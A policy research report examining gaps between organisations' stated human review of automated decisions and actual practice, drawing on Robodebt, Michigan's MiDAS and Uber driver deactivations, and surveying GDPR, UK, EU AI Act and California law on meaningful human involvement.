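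Other registers have similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register and found a lot of information on technical capabilities and efficiency but little on how staff use their discretion. Many countries have less than this. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites a survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government but only three had a mandatory list of uses.

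### Neglect, incentives and audits of paper

Neglect is the simplest explanation for an outdated claim, since the claim stays in place if nobody updates it. Organisations often create an oversight role without giving it enough people. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO also asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's official principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). Ten hand-picked projects can't represent the whole department, but they show that some project staff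 had not turned the official principles into requirements.

The American inventories also show signs of ordinary administrative confusion. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies filled in 110 previously blank answers about whether a system needed security approval, and left blank 89 that they had answered before. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the new answers and Veterans Affairs for 84 of the new blanks. This looks more like two departments handling a form differently than officials hiding particular systems.

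The other common explanation is that organisations keep the claim because they benefit from it. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, said that government bodies assess their own risks and have an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk, because they then have fewer requirements to meet. Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in European law. Some data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a proposed liability law, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore gain by mentioning a human without explaining what the human did. These incentives are evidence of a motive, but not of how often anyone acts on it. Wilson and colleagues are still planning their study of what the people "in the loop" do.

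Neglect can be better distinguished from incentives by comparing how quickly an organisation reports adding and dropping safeguards than by checking whether its errors overstate or understate review. If it announces new safeguards within a week but takes two years to mention that it has dropped one, neglect alone is a poor explanation. Careless record-keepers should normally understate review about as often as they overstate it, but a document that starts by claiming 100% review can only become an overstatement, even if nobody intends to mislead.

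Audits could catch either problem, but many auditors compare one document with another. At the bank, an auditor might ask for the oversight policy, the committee's minutes and the handlers' training records. All three would agree, because they repeat the promise of full review from the same original document. GAO's February 2026 check of the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory had a similar limit. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that GAO found the required information in the inventory, but that the entries include little about how immigration enforcement tools perform.

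New York City had this difficulty with a law that requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and found its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's regulator found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the regulator had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law concerns bias rather than human review, but a regulator who starts from published documents will have the same trouble with either.

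Auditors find more when they examine the system itself. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) examined who had access to the algorithms and their data. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access, and a well-written access policy could easily have hidden that.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer a theory that covers both the incentive and the weak audits. They argue that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. These procedures often reduce efficiency, so an organisation that enforced them strictly would work badly. But it would lose support if it openly abandoned them. In what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, the organisation keeps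 the procedures on paper, lets staff do the job in whatever way is practical, and avoids close inspection, which would expose the difference.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that the gap between documents and practice will be widest where outsiders can't easily inspect the results. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker can't survive on good procedures alone. It is much harder to inspect what a school has taught, so people judge schools by whether they have qualified teachers and the right courses. Human review is more like the school, because outsiders can see that reviewers exist but not how many errors they catch. If this is right, publishing the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch would do more to close the gap than adding another policy. Their paper is theoretical and draws on earlier studies of organisations such as schools and hospitals, and nobody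 seems to have tested its predictions on the review of AI decisions.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity to judge independently. They present their paper as a perspective piece and don't estimate how common the problem is. The audits and the work of Das and colleagues are more useful for figures on inaccurate records than any of these essays and theories, but they provide little information about motives.

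Neglect probably explains most gaps in their first months. It is a less convincing explanation after several annual reviews, each of which gave someone a reason to check the routing rule, if nobody has done so. By then, staff may sense that an accurate figure would be unwelcome. Meyer and Rowan might not call this dishonest. They thought decoupled organisations run on a shared assumption that everyone is doing their job properly, and wrote that such confidence is "in no way fraudulent".

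### Outdated or knowingly false

A document that was accurate when written is outdated if the people who now issue it don't know that practice has changed, and knowingly false if they do. The text can be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs evidence of who knew what and when. That evidence may also matter for legal liability.

At the bank, the operations team raised the limit to £500 in October, and the compliance officer signed the document again in January. The investigator could start with those two dates, which show that the statement was false when the officer signed it, but not that the officer knew. An email from November giving the officer the 55% figure would be much stronger evidence. So would a monthly report that showed the same figure to the directors who later approved the website.

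Drafts can also give evidence of an author's intent. Suppose someone changed "all decisions" to "all decisions in scope" a week after the October exemption. The new sentence is literally true, but its author probably knew that some decisions were now out of scope. The author may have been trying to be accurate, or to keep reassuring readers even though some decisions were no longer reviewed. If the author also added a list of the exempt decisions, accuracy is the more likely motive.

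Some people avoid finding out whether the document is true, which falls between ignorance and deceit. A compliance officer who asks what share of decisions people review, hears that it is "complicated" and signs anyway doesn't know that the document is false, but has reason to doubt it. An investigator could look for unanswered questions like this, and at what happened once someone raised the discrepancy. Staff who had simply missed a change in practice would normally correct the text within weeks of hearing about it.

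Public records rarely contain enough to answer this question. The Department of Homeland Security used a tool called Hurricane Score in managing individual cases, and acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient. Its 2024 entry reported an established process for contesting an outcome, but in 2025 the department reported that the law ruled out an appeal. Das and colleagues found no explanation for the change. The 2024 answer may have been a mistake, the rules may have changed, or officials may have read the question differently in 2025. Finding out would require the department's drafts and correspondence, and records of what happened to people who tried to contest their score.

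## What happened where human review was removed or was missing?

Investigators have obtained drafts, emails and sworn testimony in a few cases, usually after an automated system had harmed many people. Two of the best documented, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, involve public benefits. In a third case, a regulator fined Uber for blocking drivers' accounts automatically. Each of the three documents part of the pattern in which a promise of full review gradually becomes false, but none shows all of it.

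### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations to prevent a repeat.

Australians on income support tell the government what they earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared these reports with tax records for years and treated a mismatch as a lead. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers manually reviewed the mismatches DHS chose to pursue, though it didn't pursue them all.

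In 2015, DHS began replacing the officer's review with software. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people linked to the scheme, the software divided a person's annual pay from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the pay the person had reported for a fortnight, DHS asked them to prove that they had reported correctly. Anyone who did not prove this received a demand for repayment.

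Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no pay. Their annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of unreported pay in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An officer who checked the employment dates could have seen the mistake. Under the new process, the recipient had to find the evidence, sometimes for pay received years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010–11.

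The change took more than a year. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, lists several versions of the scheme under different names, beginning with a 2015 pilot that had "Manual Intervention" in its title. The online platform followed in September 2016. The names suggest that officers did less over time, but they don't show how many cases an officer still examined at each stage.

Senior officials had reason to doubt the method from the start. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. It repeated its concerns to DHS in January and February 2015, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

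By the end of 2016, the scheme was drawing public criticism for inaccurate debts. DHS paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it. The Ombudsman received the 2014 advice, newer advice, and an explanation that DHS had since adjusted how it used averaging. The Royal Commission later found that this explanation was false. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and DHS restarted it. The Ombudsman had relied on the departments under investigation for the account of how the scheme worked, much like an auditor who compares one document with another.

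In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the legislation. That November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

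When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

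The A$1.76 billion measures unlawful debts, which may not all have been wrong. The Royal Commission found that averaging was frequently inaccurate, but some recipients may have been overpaid. Once the government had cancelled all the debts, it no longer needed to find out which recipients those were. Robodebt therefore has no error rate to compare with that of the officers' earlier reviews.

Establishing who had known what also took years. The Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled DSS staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, although the Royal Commission, which also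 had the power to compel evidence, had accused one of them of knowingly taking part in misleading the Ombudsman.

Robodebt is strong evidence that officials can maintain a false account of an automated system for years. However, the false account concerned the method and its legality, and these findings don't show that DHS promised an officer would examine every debt. To improve access to the facts, the Royal Commission recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the Ombudsman log what departments say during an investigation.

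### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and can penalise those who obtain benefits by fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff avoided findings of fraud because they considered them "too punitive on the claimant". The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013.

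MiDAS flagged a case if an employer reported paying someone in the same quarter that the person received benefits. If the employer hadn't given weekly figures, MiDAS divided the pay evenly among the 13 weeks. This was the same mistake as Robodebt's, over a shorter period. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits.

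MiDAS found fraud if the claimant chose the answer "I needed the money", even if they had also denied giving false information. It also found fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 or 14 days. Many people had no chance to reply, because MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years and sent questionnaires to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't pay, it arranged for the authorities to seize their tax refunds.

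The agency doesn't seem to have promised that a person would review each case, and the specification for MiDAS openly allowed automatic decisions. But a claimant who received one of the agency's letters could easily have assumed that somebody had read the file. The letters stated that the claimant's actions "indicate you intentionally misled", although the software couldn't judge intention, and they carried the name of the agency's director under the words "authorized by".

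The director, who took over in April 2014, testified that she had been unaware of any real problem. A lawyer at the agency testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the record doesn't show whether this advice went to the director, her predecessor or both.

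Claimants who appealed were among the first to expose the problem. Judges who heard the appeals noticed it as early as 2014, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A group of claimants sued in April 2015. Staff also warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off that August. But in September, when a federal official wrote that an automated system is not allowed to decide whether someone has committed fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such restriction in the regulations. In November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

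The state auditor published *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, 2016) the following February. The audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21% of its other decisions, according to the local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 8% probably understates how often the agency was right. But the low rate was a clear warning, and the agency could have calculated it while MiDAS was still running.

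The agency then reviewed its fraud findings again. In the first batch, it found that 20,965 of 22,427 cases did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate. The full results came out that August in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which separates the findings made by computer from those that also went to an investigator:

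| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed again | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The table leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved on appeal.

The agency did not send cases to investigators at random, and the two groups may have been very different, so the difference between the 85% and 44% error rates does not show that investigators reduced errors. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply. This was fair, since silence doesn't prove fraud, but it means that some of the 85% reflects a change of rule and not new evidence. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not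 entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The figures also can't show what share of errors investigators caught, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a finding of fraud. The table leaves out flagged cases that an investigator looked at and correctly dropped, and there may have been many.

Still, a reversal rate of 44% is very high for decisions that an investigator handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding depended on averaging wages over a quarter. According to the court, staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. People who have to follow the same rules as the software will usually reach the same answer,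 however carefully they read the file.

It is also unclear how many cases a person dealt with. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of the fraud findings might have been automatic in the claimants' sense. But in its own table, the agency classed 40,195 of 62,784 findings, or 64%, as resolved by computer. People were therefore involved in about 85% or about 36% of the findings, depending on the definition. The claimants first alleged that people hardly ever reviewed the findings, but later dropped this claim and argued that the review was cursory.

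The software's log was more useful than people's recollections. At each stage of a case, MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the computer had acted. In one claimant's case, an employee typed in some old handwritten answers and opened an investigation. About four hours later, "batch" moved the case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". Yet one employee testified that she saw no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the case herself. In a different claimant's case, employees' names appeared beside every entry but one. An investigator relying only on testimony would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

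The agency reviewed the cases of 49,910 people and promised them more than $20.8 million in refunds. A state spreadsheet provided to the court put the number of people whose fraud cases had involved MiDAS in some way at 67,740. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund even though he had appealed on time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money.

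The State of Michigan (2022) settled a class action by Bauserman and others for $20 million. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic decisions, and the settlement covered only about 3,000 people. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the agency first collected money before 9 March 2015, so the number of people in the settlement is a poor measure of how many the system harmed.

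Michigan's fund for penalties and interest also grew, from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That growth may have made a sudden rise in fraud cases look like a success, though it doesn't prove the agency wanted false findings. By the end of 2016, a spokesman was saying that trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

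### Uber's driver deactivations

A group of drivers sued Uber after it permanently closed their accounts. Like witnesses from the Michigan agency, Uber told the court that people had been involved in its decisions. It said that its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in April 2023, overturning a lower court on the point, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court found Uber had not shown the checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures showing what happened in other cases after Uber warned a driver and temporarily blocked the account. If the Risk team had often cleared drivers whom the software suspected, records of those cases would have been good evidence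 for Uber.

Another complaint began in France in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, went to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case was passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them.

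The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it could block them permanently. CNIL, the French authority, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026). Some drivers were suspected of taking detours to inflate the fare, or of accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. A human reviewer could have asked a driver whether there was a good reason for a detour, such as a closed road, before cutting off their income.

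Uber disagrees with the decision. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews and chances for drivers to dispute a suspension, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which directly contradicts the regulator.

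Much of Uber's statement could be true even if the regulator is right. A policy can "include human reviews" if people review permanent closures for fraud while software imposes every temporary block. The court judgment is also compatible with the fine, because they cover partly different decisions. In the court case, people had allegedly checked permanent closures, and the question was how substantial those checks were. The regulator examined temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings, and found no human involvement.

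The harm to drivers is much harder to measure. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and argues that the fine is disproportionate to such a small number. But the figure covers only one year and leaves out temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. The regulator hasn't published a total either, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The fine can't stand in for a total because the regulator based it on Uber's turnover, and it came to about 1.85% of that. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action, which might produce a figure for lost earnings.

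According to the regulator, Uber has stopped the violations. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling on the fine. The case concerns a gap between what Uber said and what it did. It does not show a decline in review over time, because neither the judgment nor the regulator's findings identify an earlier period when Uber's staff examined these decisions carefully, or a date when they stopped.

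### Old rules and newer AI

Robodebt and MiDAS largely applied rules that people had written, such as dividing annual pay by 26 or treating a failure to respond as fraud, whereas most current AI systems learn patterns from data. Accounts of Uber's system describe software that tracked drivers' behaviour and ratings and acted on the results, but they don't explain how it calculated a suspicion of fraud.

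The error rates therefore don't carry over to newer AI. Michigan's 85% error rate mostly reflects bad rules, and a well-tested model might be wrong far less often. A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so once someone finds it, an organisation can list the people it affected. But a learned model's mistakes may have no obvious common cause, which makes them harder to find and put right.

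One could also object that these were failures of law and policy, and human reviewers would have made little difference. If DHS had ordered its officers to treat average pay as proof, the debts would have been just as unlawful. The high reversal rate among Michigan's staff-handled cases supports this objection. Reviewers who must apply a bad rule lack the authority that review requires, even if they read every page.

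But the objection goes too far, because both systems removed the step at which someone could treat the average as a lead and look for better evidence. The Michigan court accepted that an agency could use averaged pay to investigate an overpayment, but thought it unfair to find fraud on that basis alone. DHS had used mismatches as leads for years before Robodebt. An organisation can make the same change with a modern AI system by letting a risk score that used to start an investigation trigger the penalty directly. The lesson carries over in that respect, because the effect depends on what the organisation does with the output, not on how the software produced it.

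Newer AI may make the remaining reviewers' job easier, because they usually don't have to apply a logic tree and so have more room to disagree. It may also make the job harder, because a learned model's output may not come with a reason they can check, whereas anyone can see what is wrong with dividing six months' pay by 12 months. The experiments on reviewers are better evidence than Robodebt or MiDAS of how people respond to a learned model's advice.

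### How far the cases can be generalised

Cases are more likely to be published when they cause a scandal. Australia held a Royal Commission into Robodebt because it had harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and an exemption from review that saved time and did no damage would not lead to such an inquiry. All three systems also took money or work away from people, which gave them a reason to complain that people who benefit from a wrong approval don't have. These cases therefore can't show how common the pattern is, or how often organisations remove human review without causing serious harm.

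The selection probably also affects which parts of the pattern are visible. Courts and regulators ask whether an organisation broke the law, so they tend to describe the system as it was when it did the harm. They have less reason to trace how many decisions people reviewed in each earlier year. Internal documents gave journalists a closer view of a planned reduction in human review at Meta and of 1.2-second approvals at Cigna, but neither case shows the whole sequence.

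| Case | Gradual exemption | Nominal review | Documents or statements that claimed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Partly. Software replaced officers' reviews over several versions, but the share of cases reviewed in each is unknown. | Not shown. | Yes, about the method and its legality. No promise that officers would review every debt. |
| MiDAS | No. The agency introduced automatic decisions with the new system in October 2013. | Partly. Staff used the same logic trees as the software, and claimants called their review cursory. | Not shown while the system was running. Staff later testified to a human decision where the log recorded "batch". |
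| Uber | Not shown. | Yes, for the closures in the 2023 judgment, where Uber failed to prove that the checks were more than symbolic. | Yes, on the findings of the court and the regulator. Uber disputes the regulator's findings and has appealed. |

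## What does the law require of an organisation that promises human review?

Both Dutch cases against Uber involved Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The two examples in the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

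An organisation may still automate such decisions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes decisions this way and explain the logic involved.

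If a member of staff plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. An outdated claim of human review can therefore deprive people of a right without their knowing. A refused applicant who reads that "our staff review every application" has no reason to ask for human review, because it seems to have happened already.

### How much human involvement is enough

The GDPR doesn't define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, interpreted it in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically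 generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

These guidelines don't bind the courts, but the authorities that enforce the GDPR follow them. The guidelines settle the extreme cases, since nobody could consider all the relevant data in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a refusal. It is harder to judge a reviewer who spends 96 seconds on each loan account, because neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum time, override rate or catch rate.

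Software can also settle the outcome before a reviewer sees the case. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained only the general method. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

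The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

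This reasoning makes it risky to rename a decision as "triage", because an employer's ranking has probably decided the outcome for every applicant whose file the recruiter never opens. But the court didn't specify how strong the reliance has to be. Staff who nearly always agree with a score may be deferring to it or reaching the same answer independently. An organisation can defend itself better if it has tested this by having people decide the same cases again without seeing the score.

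The Dutch data protection authority published practical guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. It covers the reviewers, the design of the technology, the working process and how the organisation assigns responsibility. Time pressure or an unclear screen, for example, can prevent a capable employee from influencing the outcome. The guidance is closer to the experimental evidence on reviewers than the 2018 guidelines, which concentrate on authority and competence. But it is advice, so an organisation that ignores it doesn't automatically break the law.

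### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They came into effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", the legal blog Inside Privacy reports.

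Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The law firm Wiggin divides the test into three parts: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, which would make it harder for an organisation to call an automated refusal a recommendation.

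Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, an organisation can remove the human reviewer if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

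The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). According to an article from the legal directory Chambers, the main point for employers is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. This is close to the definition of human review used in this report. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

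The British rules make it easier for an organisation to be honest about dropping human review. A lender that stops reviewing small loans can say so, provide the safeguards and carry on, whereas in the EU it would first have to fit within one of the three exceptions. But human intervention under Article 22C may come only after a refusal and only if the applicant asks, so people who don't know something went wrong will get no review.

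Favourable decisions can also be significant decisions under Article 22A. Under the UK's separate rules for law enforcement, a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse, but Article 22A has no such limit. An organisation that automatically approves applications and sends every possible refusal to a person may therefore still owe the approved applicants the Article 22C safeguards.

### The AI Act

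The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who is entitled to public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

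Neither article generally requires a person to review each decision. Oversight has to suit the risks and the context, so a deployer may be able to comply by monitoring the system. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

For other systems, the developer's instructions may matter more than the general wording of the Act. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the deployer must follow them. If the instructions for a credit-scoring system require a person to check every refusal, a lender that exempts some refusals breaks the Act. If they require only "appropriate oversight", the lender has far more freedom.

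High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An organisation that gradually exempts decisions from review over three years could therefore lawfully delete the logs from when staff still reviewed everything. The Act requires logs to identify the reviewer only for remote biometric identification.

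### What the Digital Omnibus changes

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

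The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the duties on oversight, deployers and logs.

Systems already in use when the duties start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities will eventually have to make their systems comply. It isn't clear whether a new routing rule would count as a significant design change, and an organisation could argue that it had changed only a setting.

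The part of the package that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition into a conditional permission. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, moved closer to the existing law. The Council's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

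The compromise would still loosen the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision isn't necessary for a contract if the organisation could use an effective and less intrusive method. A lender whose staff have reviewed every application for five years would struggle to explain why they can't continue. Under the compromise, automation could be "necessary" even if a person could have made the decision, so the lender would find it much easier to justify an exemption.

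The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks paused because of divisions within its largest group. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026.

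### California's rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. California comes closest, with regulations that took effect in January 2026. They include rules on the use of automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those rules. They must tell people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

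These duties apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. California defines human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who approves every output without reading the file fails the second condition. As in Europe, the rule gives businesses a reason to overstate what their reviewers do.

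Some rules for particular industries go further and require a human decision. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can't let an AI system refuse, delay or reduce care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The insurer may still approve care automatically.

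The Act sets no minimum time for a doctor's review, so a regulator would need timing data to detect sign-offs as fast as those reported at Cigna.

### When a claim of oversight is false

An organisation that promises human review and doesn't provide it can be liable even if no law required the review. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can't defend an outdated claim just by showing that nobody meant to deceive. Investors who sue for securities fraud generally do have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

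There seems to be no published enforcement case about a company that overstated how many AI decisions its staff reviewed. The closest case, against TRUSTe, did not involve AI. TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that their privacy practices met its standards, and it told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The alleged gap between its stated and actual coverage was enough for a charge of deception.

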